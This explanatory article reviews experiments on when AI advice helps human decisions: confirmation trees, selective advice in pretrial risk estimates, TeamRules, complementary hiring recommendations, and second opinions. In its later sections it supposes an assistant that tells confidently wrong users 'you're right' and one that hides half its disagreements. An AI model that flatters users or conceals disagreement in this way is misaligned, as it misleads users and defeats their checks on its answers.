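| Strong | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

A clinic could therefore let trainees make the first judgment and save its senior doctors for the disagreements.

Shared mistakes are harder to fix because when the person and the AI make the same error, they agree, and nobody calls in a second person. Berger and colleagues calculated that when people's and the AI's answers are highly correlated, the tree can't beat both the AI alone and a majority of three people, however accurate the people and the AI are.

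The basic version also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Designers can change this by adjusting how much evidence the AI needs before giving the riskier answer. At the extreme, an AI judging leftover rice would always call it unsafe, and the user would eat it only if two people separately judged it safe.

### Giving advice only when it should help

Users often have no second person to ask, but a system can choose when to give advice. In Noti and Chen's experiment on pretrial risk, people made better estimates when they received advice only in selected cases than when they always received it. Noti and Chen trained their program on 6,250 estimates from an earlier study, each labeled by whether the algorithm or the person had been closer to the truth. In the new experiment, the program showed the algorithm's estimate in 37% of cases.

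An earlier experiment that always showed people the algorithm's estimate gave good reason to hold advice back. People's first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 66% of cases. When their first estimates were more accurate than the algorithm's, seeing its estimate made theirs worse 32% of the time.

Constant advice also made people imitate the algorithm. The algorithm never estimated a defendant's risk as zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did either. People without advice gave that answer 10.5% of the time and were unusually accurate when they did. People with selective advice gave it 11.0% of the time, so they kept useful knowledge that the algorithm lacked.

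However, people with selective advice missed more of the defendants who went on to break their release terms. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, they missed 51% of these defendants, compared with 42% under constant advice. They also wrongly rated fewer of the harmless defendants as high risk (23%, compared with 38%), so whether selective advice is an improvement depends on which mistake is worse.

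Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, also model whether the person will accept the advice. Their algorithm, TeamRules, gives advice in the form of simple if-then rules. It chooses the rules that minimise the total, over all cases, of

(chance the person accepts) × (1 if the decision is wrong, otherwise 0) + α × (1 if the advice contradicts the person, otherwise 0)

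α is how bad it is to make someone consider a contradiction, relative to how bad a wrong decision is. The system also stays silent if the person is less than 50% likely to accept the contradiction.

The tests used only simulated people. The table shows error rates on loan decisions when contradictions carry no penalty (α = 0). "Always advised" means the person received rules chosen only for accuracy.

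| How the simulated person uses advice | No advice | Always advised | TeamRules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it only where their own judgment is poor | 22.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Usually does so | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
| Accepts it only where their own judgment is good | 22.0% | 41.2% | 22.0% |

Constant advice is best for someone who knows exactly when to take it. For someone who takes it at the wrong times, it nearly doubles the error rate, which TeamRules avoids by giving no advice. Real people fall between these extremes, and for them the gain from TeamRules was small.

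An assistant that copied this rule would stay silent when a user was confidently wrong, because that user would probably reject the correction. This silence does no harm in the simulation, where rejected advice has no effect, but a real user might reject an objection today and remember it tomorrow, or look it up. If the assistant went beyond silence and said "you're right" whenever it expected a correction to fail, it would be sycophantic.

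### Advice built around what the user knows

A system can also adapt its recommendations to what the user already knows. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024, updated November 2026) tested this with 1,083 people, who each made 25 imaginary hiring decisions. Participants could see the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Every engineer was a good hire, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Using only their own information, either a person or an algorithm could be right at most 76% of the time.

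One group received "predictive" recommendations, which were the most accurate the algorithm could make by itself. The algorithm recommended hiring a personality type if at least half of all applicants of that type were good. Another group received "complementary" recommendations, which left engineers out of that calculation because people needed no help with them. The two sets differed only for type E, which the complementary version recommended rejecting. Two other groups received versions that sometimes gave no recommendation.

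| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Recommendations overruled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 20% |
| Predictive, sometimes silent | 78.8% | 24% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 26% |
| Complementary, sometimes silent | 80.1% | 28% |

The complementary recommendations would have been no more accurate than the predictive ones if people had followed them blindly. They were wrong about type E engineers, but people knew that engineers were good and could ignore the recommendations in those cases. The simulated assistants in Inkpen and colleagues' blood-vessel study also made their mistakes where people could easily reject them. People overruled the complementary recommendations more often than the predictive ones and still made better decisions, which is another reason not to judge an assistant by how often it and its users agree.

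The experiment made this unusually easy, because participants had a chart showing which applicants were good and a description of how the algorithm worked. Even so, participants with the complementary, sometimes silent version made about five mistakes in 25 decisions, while a perfectly rational person would have made one. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that more complicated recommendations are harder to use.

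Designers of a general assistant can't see what each user knows. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest finding out where people make mistakes without help and concentrating recommendations there. For an assistant, that might mean saying little about a cook's recipe and more about how long the rice sat out.

### Showing people more opinions

A simpler idea is to show the user a second opinion next to the AI's. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in *Does More Advice Help?*, with three experiments in which people judged film reviews as positive or negative. In the first, 428 people saw an AI's prediction for each of 20 reviews, and some also saw another person's judgment. People who saw a second opinion followed fewer of the AI's wrong predictions but also rejected more of its right ones. Their accuracy did not change significantly, although they took longer and felt more confident in their correct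 answers.

The AI was wrong on only five of the 20 reviews, so the benefit could disappear if people rejected slightly more good advice. Some of the second opinions were also poor. One group saw judgments from people who agreed with the AI only about 30% of the time. Since the AI was right on 75% of the reviews, those people could have been right on at most about 55%.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, the effects were similar whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI. The third experiment let 336 people choose whether to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed fewer of the AI's wrong predictions without rejecting more of its correct ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People who choose to ask may differ from those who don't, so this result is less certain than the others.

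The confirmation tree also adds a second opinion, but the first person doesn't have to weigh it. Participants in Lu and colleagues' study had to interpret disagreements between their two advisors, and they mostly responded by trusting the AI less in general.

Showing disagreement within a single AI's advice may have no effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 study, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. The AI gave everyone an overall verdict, and half of the participants also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the written specifications. The table shows how seeing the separate verdicts affected their decisions.

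| Separate verdicts | Followed correct advice: hidden → shown | Rejected wrong advice: hidden → shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with each other | 71% → 80% | 38% → 25% |
| Disagreed with each other | 69% → 69% | 46% → 47% |

Showing the separate verdicts made people follow the overall advice more often when the verdicts agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong, and made no difference when they disagreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time in both cases, so ignoring the disagreement was reasonable, but treating the agreement as confirmation was a mistake. Participants couldn't have learned this because they received no feedback. All the verdicts came from GPT-5.1, and two answers from one model are weak confirmation of each other, even from separate runs.

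### What a chat assistant can borrow

The people in these experiments did not converse with an AI, so any lesson for chat assistants is partly a guess. Keeping the first two judgments separate seems to be the easiest part of the confirmation tree to copy. An app could ask for the user's answer, withhold it from the model until the model has answered, and then show both. If the user has already given an opinion, the app could ask the model the question again without it.

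Noti and Chen report that people in an earlier pretrial experiment did best when they committed to an estimate before seeing the algorithm's. But asking for the user's answer first has a drawback, since people discount advice partly because they already have an answer of their own. Asking first therefore makes most sense when the user knows something the model doesn't, or when the app will do more with a disagreement than leave the user to resolve it.

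It can, however, suggest a check. Suppose a user in the running example accepts every answer on which they and the assistant agree, and looks up the rest in a source that is always right. They would make 38 checks per 100 questions and be right 94% of the time. If they instead followed the assistant and checked 38 questions at random, they would be right about 88% of the time. If a check takes ten minutes and a mistake wastes an hour, as assumed earlier, a user who followed the assistant without checking after a disagreement would lose 22 minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile. It is not worthwhile after an independent assistant agrees.

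Besides a second person, the check could be a food-safety agency's guidance on rice, a clause in the contract, or a test that runs the code. Another AI model may do if nothing better is available, but it may share the first one's mistakes.

This procedure still needs an assistant that doesn't hide its disagreements, because disagreement prompts the check. If the assistant hides half of them, the user makes only 19 checks and is right 82% of the time instead of 94%. Checking only disagreements can't reveal that others are hidden, so the app should also suggest checking an occasional agreement, chosen at random. With an assistant that hides half its disagreements, these checks would find mistakes more than twice as often as with an independent one.
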